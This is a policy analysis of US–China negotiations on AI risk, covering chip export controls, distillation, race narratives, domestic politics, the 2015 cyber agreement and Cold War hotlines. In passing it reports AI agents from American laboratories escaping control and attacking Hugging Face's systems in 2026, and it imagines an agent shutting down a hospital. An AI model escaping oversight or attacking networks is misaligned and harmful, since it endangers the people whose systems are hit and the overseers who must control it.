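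Sales remained small after approvals began. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August. Together with Alibaba, they had been cleared in January to buy more than 400,000. China's economic planning agency approves each purchase separately and makes the companies keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. On 20 November Bessent still spoke of "a paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times.

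He attributed the low orders to China's wish to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". The low orders do not mean that Chinese developers have enough chips. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed is authentic, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. Beijing seems to be accepting a shortage now so that Chinese chipmakers keep their customers. That weakens Washington's bargaining position, because permission to buy the H200 is worth less to a government that is itself limiting purchases.

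AsiaOne reported in July that the US government had also left more than 100 Chinese companies off its main trade blacklist to avoid tension with China. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, said the administration was treating export controls as a "bargaining chip".

In all these cases, Washington was bargaining for minerals, money or calmer relations. The two commitments on AI, from 2024 and September 2026, came without any announced change to the chip rules. The United States tightened those rules within 16 days of the Lima statement, so it probably had not offered looser controls in exchange. Trade representative Jamieson Greer said the September 2026 session on AI in New York did not cover chips or chipmaking equipment. The two governments may have made a private exchange, but American officials have usually been quick to publicize what they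 obtained for a chip concession.

### The pressures before Miami

Jensen Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of the controls, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits him with helping to reverse the 2025 ban on chip sales to China. He left after the press reported on his relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and was formerly an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials suspected her of passing information to Beijing, and the Commerce Department had investigated Megaspeed over possible chip smuggling.

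The spying allegation is unproven. On the day Jensen Huang resigned, the US attorney general said the Justice Department had not decided whether Alice Huang was a spy, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026). Beijing denies the allegation, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Even so, the affair made it politically harder to defend chip sales to China. BIS released its rule on remote access four days after the resignation. Officials must have drafted a rule of that length earlier, so the affair probably affected its timing more than its content. Bessent said that Trump and Xi did not discuss the case in Shenzhen.

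Congress may soon limit the administration's ability to relax chip export controls in a deal with China. Members of both parties want to add chip provisions to the annual defence authorisation bill this month, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. The provisions would tighten export limits, require exported chips to report their location and restrict Chinese use of chips through cloud services. A president can suspend a Commerce Department rule during a negotiation, as Trump did with the Affiliates Rule, but would need Congress to repeal a law.

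Location tracking might also give Beijing a new reason to refuse American chips, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20. The American chip industry's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, objects for other reasons. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) called such mechanisms untested and "potentially infeasible".

The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on 15 November promising to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security, VOA reports. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative launched in December 2025 to secure technology supply chains. The State Department said at the launch that it did not mean to isolate any country. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings".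 Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both signed, but a day later both faced new American licence requirements.

### Copying models by their outputs

Chip controls cannot stop distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on answers from American models. To get those answers, a developer needs only accounts with the American company, which it can open under false names or through intermediaries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

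Anthropic's figures come from its own records, which outsiders cannot check. DeepSeek had said in material published with its 2025 *Nature* article that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, although some web pages in its training data contained them. Developers in many countries legitimately use distillation on their own models, and it can be hard to prove where a rival's training data came from.

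Copying AI models through distillation matters to the talks on AI risk partly because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. It also shortens the lead that chip controls can give the United States. If the Institute for Progress is right that distillation closes about half of the American lead, China would give up more by agreeing to stop it than by promising to report accidents. China has made no public offer on distillation.

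### A truce that ends on 10 January

The suspensions agreed after Busan were due to end in November 2026. The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, and China has extended its suspension of some rare-earth controls until January, according to a Financial Times report cited by Sky News Arabia (2026). The US government complains that China has not supplied American companies with rare earths as freely as it promised. Bessent raised this with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in July, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*.

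When Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December, they will have less than four weeks left to extend the truce. Beijing has already threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule. In a 17 November statement quoted in The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, China's Commerce Ministry said the rule went against what the leaders had agreed. China's easiest way to carry out its threat would be to let its rare-earth controls return.

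### Do the controls help or hurt the AI talks?

Supporters of the controls argue that they give Washington leverage and time. The Affiliates Rule is good evidence of leverage, since China suspended its own controls when the United States suspended the rule. As far as outsiders know, Washington has not tried to use that leverage to obtain a commitment on AI safety. The shortage of chips in China supports the claim about time. However, Huang, who had an obvious commercial interest in opposing the controls, argued that they had been a failure because they spurred Chinese chipmakers to develop faster, according to TRT Global's *Kontrol ekspor AS atas chip AI ke China adalah 'kegagalan'*. Extra time also makes AI safer only if governments or developers use it for that purpose, and the two governments held no AI talks for about twenty months after January 2025.

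Critics answer that the controls convince Beijing that American talk of safety is really about containment. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead gives Chinese officials reason to think so, and their conduct in Geneva fits this view. The timing of the talks supports this view less. Washington extended the controls a month before the Woodside summit, and Xi still agreed to AI talks. The extension took effect two days after the summit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and China still sent a delegation to Geneva. In November 2026 Beijing angrily protested the remote-access rule, but Xi met Trump two days later. By Bessent's account, the two leaders reached their understanding on military AI on the day the rule took effect.

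The critics' best evidence is that the round of AI talks reported for 27 November apparently did not take place, although neither government has blamed the chip rule. The record so far suggests that the controls do not stop China from talking about AI but do make it suspicious of proposals that would slow its own developers.

A third view is that the governments can keep chips and AI risk apart, as they did in New York, but the same people handle both subjects. BIS described the remote-access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Bessent's department was therefore directing new chip restrictions while he prepared the AI dialogue. In China, the Commerce Ministry both announces the AI dialogue and threatens the countermeasures.

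AI risk is easiest to negotiate separately from chip export controls when the commitments don't involve computing power. A government can warn of an escaped AI agent regardless of which chips its companies use. Limits on training frontier models would be much harder to separate from export controls, because the two countries would probably measure a training run by the computing power it used. China would then have good reason to ask why it should accept a limit while Washington was also restricting its chips.

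## Race narratives and domestic politics in both countries

The most common American argument against limits on AI is that the United States is racing China and must not slow down. In May 2026, a week after the Beijing summit, Trump used this argument to postpone his own government's planned executive order, which would have created a voluntary process for officials to examine advanced models before release. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* reports that he called off the signing hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. By 2 June, less than two weeks later, he had signed an order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models.

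The race argument could do more damage to an agreement with China. It depends on the claims that China is trying to build the same thing as the American laboratories and that whoever builds it first will keep the advantage.

### A small game

Suppose each government can either restrain its AI developers for safety or let them race. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a government, given what its rival does.

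| Own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival will restrain itself is *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, because it is worth nothing if the rival races. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 80 per cent should hold back, since restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. At 50 per cent it should race, even though both countries would be better off if both held back.

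If the payoff of racing alone is 5 instead of 3, because leaders expect the winner to dominate for good, then racing is worth 2 + 3*p*. That is always more than 4*p*, so a government would race even if it were certain that the other side would hold back. Both governments would reason this way, and each would end up with 2 when it could have had 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call the earlier version, with a payoff of 3, a stag hunt.

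If the AI race is a stag hunt, anything that makes a rival's restraint more believable can change a country's decision, including an exchange of safety tests or a record of honest warnings. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone is useless, and an agreement would need penalties, or inspections that detected cheating before the cheater gained from it.

The race narrative makes leaders think they are in the prisoner's dilemma. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, states it in its strongest form in Thiessen's newspaper column *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026). He argues that better AI builds better AI, so a country that falls behind may never catch up, whereas in the Cold War the United States could always build more missiles. The narrative also does harm in the stag hunt, because people who insist that Beijing will never slow down are telling leaders that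 *p* is close to zero.

The game leaves out an important risk. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the winner might lose control of what it had built. If AI improves itself as fast as Brose expects, winning would look more valuable but also be more dangerous, because there would be less time to find out whether the AI was safe. A leader who took that risk seriously might put the payoff of racing alone well below 3.

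### Who says there is a race

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Politicians in both parties talk this way. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who wants to beat China by outracing it rather than by adopting "European style regulations", and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, who warned that falling behind on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere". It also quotes Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon chief, who wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend.

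Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* shows that companies have used the claim of a race with China for years. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided it was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the White House for the Action Plan, in support of requests that included looser copyright rules for training data.

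A company can profit from a true claim, and some of the people making this one plainly believe it. The critics also have backers. Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. A better reason to doubt the race claim is that people have used it to support opposite policies. Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. Biden's officials cited China when they restricted exports, and Trump's cited it when they cut regulation. If the claim can be used to justify any of these policies, it is of very little use to a president choosing among them.

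### Is China running?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, made the best-known case against the race narrative in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he calls the idea of a US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction promoted in the West. He argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

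Chinese policy documents give him good support. Beijing's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about getting AI into industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also found no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state AGI project would need. Asia Times reports that Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a World Economic Forum panel in June that China's advantage lay in its factories and its many uses for AI, and "was never about building the largest model".

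The evidence on the other side is mostly about companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and their models have stayed within months of the American ones. China also announced a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it was this plan that first alarmed Washington. Published strategies would also not reveal a secret programme.

It is also unclear how much of China's caution is a choice. Kwan Yee Ng of the safety research group Concordia AI told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories short of chips and money. If that is the main reason, the policy could change once Chinese factories make enough chips. The evidence is fairly strong that Beijing has not been running a crash programme to reach superintelligence first, but much weaker that it won't start one, particularly since Chinese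 leaders may do so in response to American talk of a race, as Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

### Would a lead last?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, argue that racing ahead partly helps a rival catch up, because knowledge about AI spreads. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors now knew the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

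Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the advantage comes from factories and experience. They say self-improving AI could also give the leader a durable advantage, but only if the gains kept compounding, and they expect shortages of hardware and power to slow progress. The question is unsettled, and Brose could be right if AI comes to do most AI research, though the record so far supports Arbel and Tokson.

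Leakage may also reduce what a country loses by restraining alone. According to ChinaTalk, if American laboratories held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap might barely change. Direct limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. The game's payoff for restraining alone should therefore perhaps be 1 instead of 0. If the payoff for racing alone is 3, this change would make restraint the better choice once *p* passed one half, but if it is 5, the change would make no difference.

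Many people in Washington say they would accept a slowdown if the US lead were larger. Qian asked several of them how large it would have to be for *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, and none had a clear answer. Without an agreed target, any lead can be called too small to justify slowing down. She thinks the fear of losing the lead is heightened by supposed Chinese advantages that have little to do with frontier models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses nearly two thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace missing chips.

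### American politics after the 2026 elections

Staff at the AI laboratories have challenged the race argument most directly. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published an open letter calling on the industry to "pace the frontier" and asking for international work on how to do it. More than 1,300 people signed it, according to the conservative Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in favour of slower progress in September, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him.

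But Amodei kept part of the race argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and should keep that lead as large as possible. Trump rejected even this version. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the executives' worries as overblown or self-serving.

His administration is less united than that suggests. Alarm over Mythos and cyberattacks, which Bessent shared, helped produce the order that Trump postponed in May. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly lobbied against it. In August a plan for a public-private body to supervise model releases stalled, while the White House considered banning Chinese open models over Nvidia's objections, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess 2026). A Chinese negotiator could reasonably wonder which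 faction would be responsible for keeping a promise.

Voters in both parties are more worried about AI than the president is. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development. Two thirds think AI is advancing too fast, and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Wiblin campaigns for strict rules and does not name the pollsters, and the results do not show whether people would accept falling behind China. He ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the issues that influenced voters in November.

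That election gave the Democrats at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress convenes in January, and some of its members want far stricter limits on AI than the White House does. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have also pressed for action on AI, but Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the outgoing House, said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China.

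Sympathy for AI rules does not extend to working with Chinese experts. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists to argue for international cooperation, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Bessent, who would soon lead the talks with Beijing, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

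### Chinese politics

Xi calls for AI safety and self-reliance in the same speeches. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he told officials to make China self-reliant in AI, from chips to basic software, and to build systems for early warning and emergency response. American chip controls strengthen the officials who care most about self-reliance, because they can argue that any limit agreed now would keep China behind the United States.

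Chinese commentators see little difference between Amodei and Trump. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, experts interviewed by Qi (2026) said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. They could point to Amodei's essay, which proposed slowing down while keeping China as far behind as possible. An American who wants Chinese help with pacing therefore faces an awkward choice, because promising to stay ahead wins votes in Washington but makes the proposal look like a trap in Beijing.

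The security agencies also limit contact between the two countries. In 2025 Chinese authorities told the country's leading AI figures to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. This protects secrets, but it also keeps away the people best able to explain how a Chinese laboratory tests its models. Washington has also created obstacles, such as by putting the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist.

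Chinese scientists do press for safety. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has joined Western colleagues in warning about extreme risks from AI. In February 2025 Chinese researchers and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke cite the association as one sign that China is keen to cooperate.

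These people have to persuade the leadership from inside. The party controls the press, no opposition can take up their cause in an election, and employees who published a letter like the American one would be taking a serious risk. What Washington says can therefore weaken their case. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China.

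### What negotiators can sign and keep

An American president can make a political commitment without Congress, so domestic politics mainly limits what he is willing to promise. Trump can defend a channel for warning each other about incidents or an exchange of test methods, because neither would slow American companies. Having told voters that whoever wins AI wins everything, he would struggle to defend a shared limit on training.

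The new Congress cannot easily push the president further. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. A treaty would also need 67 Senate votes. Measures against China, such as the chip provisions proposed for the defence bill, are easier to pass. Wiblin expects majorities in both parties to support tighter controls, and presidents are reluctant to veto the defence bill. Congress is therefore more likely to pass measures that Beijing resents than ones that prove American restraint.

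Domestic safety rules could still help the talks. A law that made American laboratories test their models and report accidents would give Beijing evidence that Washington was holding its own companies back, and in the stag hunt such evidence raises *p*. The law would also outlast a change of president, unlike the dialogue Biden left to Trump.

Conservatives will judge any agreement by what China visibly does. Harding's Heritage Foundation paper *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026) advises officials to distrust guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify. China's political system makes that test hard to pass. Xi can order every ministry to comply without a vote, but no independent newspaper or parliamentary committee would expose a ministry that didn't, and he can suspend the arrangement just as easily.

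Beijing is preparing for a divided Washington. On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy, said China would meet newly elected members of both parties and wanted 2027 to be a "year of implementation", according to Lianhe Zaobao. He also complained that Americans tend to treat toughness on China as correct by definition.

Wiblin thinks only another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack could change Trump's mind or produce a veto-proof majority. The political response would depend largely on whose AI caused it. Another escape from an American laboratory would strengthen the case for restraint, but if a Chinese agent shut down an American hospital, Americans could just as easily demand that their government punish China and race harder.

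## The 2015 Obama–Xi cyber agreement as a precedent

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither the American nor the Chinese government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. By the following summer Chinese break-ins at American companies had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun more than a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement.

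### What the presidents agreed

According to the White House fact sheet *President Xi Jinping’s State Visit to the United States* (2015), the two countries agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious activity online. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded, and officials could use a hotline to escalate disputed requests.

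China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), which repeats the cyber terms almost word for word. This is good evidence that both governments accepted the same text. Biden and Xi later used the same form for their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

The agreement was a political commitment with no inspections or stated penalty. In *What Do the Obama-Xi Agreements Mean for Cyber?*, an article for the EastWest Institute think tank, McConnell wrote that the agreement broke no new ground in policy but gave officials a much-needed basis for practical work.

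### What they left out

The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage, so each government could still hack the other's ministries, armed forces and weapons makers for intelligence. Days before the summit, American officials acknowledged that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management, according to The Washington Times (2015). Intelligence agencies blamed China, but the agreement would not have forbidden the theft. Four days after the summit, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that the United States also does this kind of intelligence collection.

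The wording narrowed the promise further, because a government breaks it only by "knowingly" supporting a theft with the "intent" of helping companies. Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. According to the White House transcript, *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama accepted this and said he could not guarantee the actions of every American either.

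### Why Beijing agreed

The United States had spent more than a year pressing China over commercial hacking. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for breaking into American companies. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, states that the United States had never before charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. China denied the charges and suspended a joint working group on cyber issues. The officers were unlikely to stand trial, but the indictment showed Beijing how much American investigators could find out about such hacking.

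In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let him freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking. In late August the press reported that his officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September he told American business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China this was "not just a matter of us being mildly upset". Xi was due in Washington the following week for his first state visit. He had already sent Meng Jianzhu, the party's top security official, to negotiate, and the two sides settled the terms in a hurry. Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place when he announced the agreement.

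Xi also had his own reasons to make the agreement. New sanctions would have spoiled the state visit, and at the joint news conference he asked the United States to ease export controls on civilian technology. At home, he was running a campaign against corruption and trying to bring the army's hacking units under central control. An officer who used army computers to steal designs for a company was therefore a discipline problem for Xi, regardless of Obama's objections.

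### What the security companies found

In June 2016, FireEye published the fullest count of Chinese hacking. Its researchers studied 72 groups that they believed were based in China or worked in China's interests. They identified 262 break-ins by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number started falling in mid-2014 and was down 90 per cent after two years, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). It dropped again just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity. American intelligence officials largely shared FireEye's conclusions, according to Sanger's *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (2016).

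FireEye could count only the break-ins it saw, mainly through its own customers and products. It also counted each break-in equally, whether the hackers took a company's entire design archive or nothing. However, Laura Galante, the company's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune (2016) that the volume of stolen data had also fallen.

However, the hacking continued. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them entered the networks of four firms that make semiconductors or chemicals used to produce them, though FireEye did not see any data being taken. Another group gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company. Both armies and manufacturers could use such software, and FireEye acknowledged that it could not classify such thefts without knowing who used the data.

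CrowdStrike, another American security company, had announced in October 2015 that Chinese hackers were still attacking the companies the agreement was meant to protect. Its software had blocked attacks on seven American companies, five in technology and two in pharmaceuticals (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). Addady (2015) counted 11 attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline, the first on 26 September, while Xi was still in the United States.

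The attacks CrowdStrike reported were weaker evidence that China had broken the agreement than the headlines suggested. The emptywheel blog post *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof of Ongoing* (2015) pointed out that CrowdStrike had stopped the hackers before they took anything, so nobody could know what they would have done with the data. Governments also hack technology companies for security reasons, as the United States did with the Chinese company Huawei. Dmitri Alperovitch, CrowdStrike's co-founder, told eWEEK that his company had no specific information about the chain of command behind the attacks. Three weeks was also a short time for an order from Xi to reach every army unit and contractor.

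CrowdStrike and FireEye could both have been right. CrowdStrike counted attempted break-ins over about a month, which is too short to reveal a trend, while FireEye counted successful break-ins over more than three years. Chinese groups may have kept probing American companies while getting into far fewer of them.

### How the agreement broke down

The ministerial dialogue began on time in December 2015 and met three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced it with a dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met only once, in October 2017, and restated the 2015 commitments.

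In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published the results of an investigation into Chinese trade practices. In a memorandum on the findings (Federal Register, 2018), Trump accused China of conducting and supporting theft from American companies' networks, and directed officials to prepare tariffs. The Trade Representative's office claimed that China had violated the 2015 agreement, according to *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage* (Mitchell, 2018). Yet in July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's compliance. The trade office had tariffs to justify, and its complaint went beyond what the agreement covered. The memorandum includes theft that helped China modernise its armed forces, which the agreement did not prohibit.

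That December, American prosecutors indicted two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, for hacking in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service. Their group had allegedly broken into companies that manage computer systems for other firms, which gave it a way into those firms' networks in at least 12 countries. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation. Neither man was in American custody, so no court tested the evidence.

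The security company CrowdStrike also found that China was the most active state in its data for the first half of 2018, although that ranking covers every kind of espionage. Chinese hacking has continued since, lately with the help of AI.

### Did the agreement work?

The order of events rules out the simplest account, in which Xi gave his word and the hacking fell.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | An American security company traces years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit |
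| February 2014 | Xi takes charge of a new party group on internet security |
| May 2014 | The United States indicts five Chinese army officers |
| Mid-2014 | Break-ins in FireEye's data begin to fall |
| April 2015 | Obama authorises sanctions on hackers |
| 25 September 2015 | Obama and Xi announce the agreement |
| 31 December 2015 | China reorganises its armed forces and raises the rank of its cyber units |
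| March 2018 | The US Trade Representative reports continued theft |
| December 2018 | The United States indicts two alleged hackers for China's intelligence service |

The agreement may still have kept break-ins low for a year or two. The extra drop before Xi's visit suggests that Chinese leaders could reduce the hacking when they had a reason to, though this is only an inference from the dates.

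The 2014 indictments fit the timing of the drop in hacking much better. Late in 2015, US officials said the indictments had led China's military to scale back its commercial hacking, according to *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. Those officials had an interest in showing that their policy worked.

Military reform is a common rival explanation for the decline. The formal reorganisation came too late to have started it, but Xi's anti-corruption campaign and his efforts to centralise control were already under way. Reform could also help explain why the theft resumed. The officers indicted in 2014 belonged to the army, while the men indicted in 2018 allegedly worked with the intelligence service, so some commercial hacking may have moved from one to the other.

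The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Prosecutors dated the campaign against computer service companies to about 2014, when FireEye's numbers started to fall. A hacker who enters a firm through its trusted supplier can look like an ordinary technician. FireEye also described a group that replaced its tools after a report exposed one of them in late 2014. But it found no coordinated change in methods, and better concealment would not explain why some groups were seen attacking targets elsewhere. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters (2016) that one group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and was now targeting Russian government and diplomatic networks.

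The most likely explanation is that American pressure and Xi's own reforms started the decline and the agreement helped to sustain it. The 90 per cent figure probably overstates the improvement, because some of the remaining hackers were more careful and chose their targets better.

### What carries over to AI

The 2015 agreement was possible because it was narrow. Both governments kept the spying they cared about most and gave up one practice. A similar promise on AI might require each government to stop its developers from testing AI agents on systems connected to the other country's hospitals or power grids, but leave both free to build any models they liked.

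The 2015 promise depended on the purpose of a theft, so an American company could prove that Chinese hackers had stolen from it without proving that the promise had been broken. Violations of a promise about AI would be easier to prove if it covered acts, such as an AI agent entering a hospital's network, regardless of their purpose.

Obama had also tied the threatened sanctions to one kind of behaviour, commercial cyber theft, so Xi could expect to avoid them by curbing it. By 2018, theft was one of many complaints behind Trump's tariffs, and stopping it would probably not have ended the tariffs. Washington has not publicly tied its chip controls to China's conduct on AI in this way.

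The 2015 text was much more specific about people and dates than the AI commitments of September 2026. It named the agencies on each side, set a deadline for the first meeting and assigned ministers to check whether officials had answered requests. Both sides met that deadline, whereas the AI round due in November 2026 apparently did not take place.

But the 2015 agreement was easier for Washington than one on AI would be. Obama said the United States did not steal secrets for commercial gain, so by his account he gave up nothing. American companies lead in AI, and American AI agents caused the best-known escapes of 2026, so limits on AI would restrict the United States at least as much as China.

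Compliance with an AI agreement would usually be harder to check, too. A hacker has to enter someone else's network, and the victim can hire a company to investigate. FireEye's analysts looked at clues such as the language settings in malware, the hackers' working hours and the servers they reused. Security companies also had a commercial reason to publish their findings, so the public could follow China's conduct, however imperfectly, without relying on either government.

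An AI agent that broke into a foreign network would leave similar traces. But countries could break other promises about AI without accessing each other's computers. China might promise to keep research on dangerous viruses out of its models' training data, for example, or the United States might promise that an officer would approve every target its drones attacked. If either broke its promise, there would be no hacking victim to call in investigators, so the other government would have to rely on spies, defectors or access its rival had agreed to give.

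Open-weight models are a partial exception, because outsiders can test what information they can produce. Chinese developers release most of their leading models with open weights, so some Chinese promises about training would be easier to check than American ones.

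## Cold War risk-reduction agreements and US–China military hotlines

Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union made five main risk-reduction agreements to keep an accident or misreading from starting a war. The United States and China have tried similar arrangements since 1998, with much poorer results.

| Agreement | What prompted it | Message or rule | People at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
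| Hotline, 1963 | The Cuban missile crisis, when some messages took many hours | Any urgent text from one leader to the other | Leaders and their advisers, with operators and translators on duty |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Arms talks, and fear of an unauthorised launch | Immediate notice of a nuclear accident or of interference with warning systems | Leaders, through the hotline |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Collisions and dangerous flights near ships | Rules of conduct, signals, and notice of hazardous exercises | Captains and pilots, then naval attachés and admirals |
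| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Nuclear tension in the early 1980s | Notices that arms agreements require | Translators and experts in Washington and Moscow |
| Missile-launch notification, 1988 | The danger of mistaking a test for an attack | Date, launch area and impact area, at least 24 hours ahead | Staff of the same centres |

### Messages between leaders

According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the United States and the Soviet Union chose a teletype link, which prints written messages, for their hotline because a telephone call could lead to outbursts, hasty decisions and mistranslations. Operators tested the line every hour. The Pentagon often sent baseball scores, and the Kremlin often sent passages from Russian literature (eNCA, *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*).

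Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin sent the first substantive hotline message on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet crews nearby might have thought the United States was entering the war, so Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Kosygin, who had not heard of the attack, passed the explanation on to Egypt. Of all the Cold War messages, Johnson's explanation is the closest to what an AI incident channel would carry.

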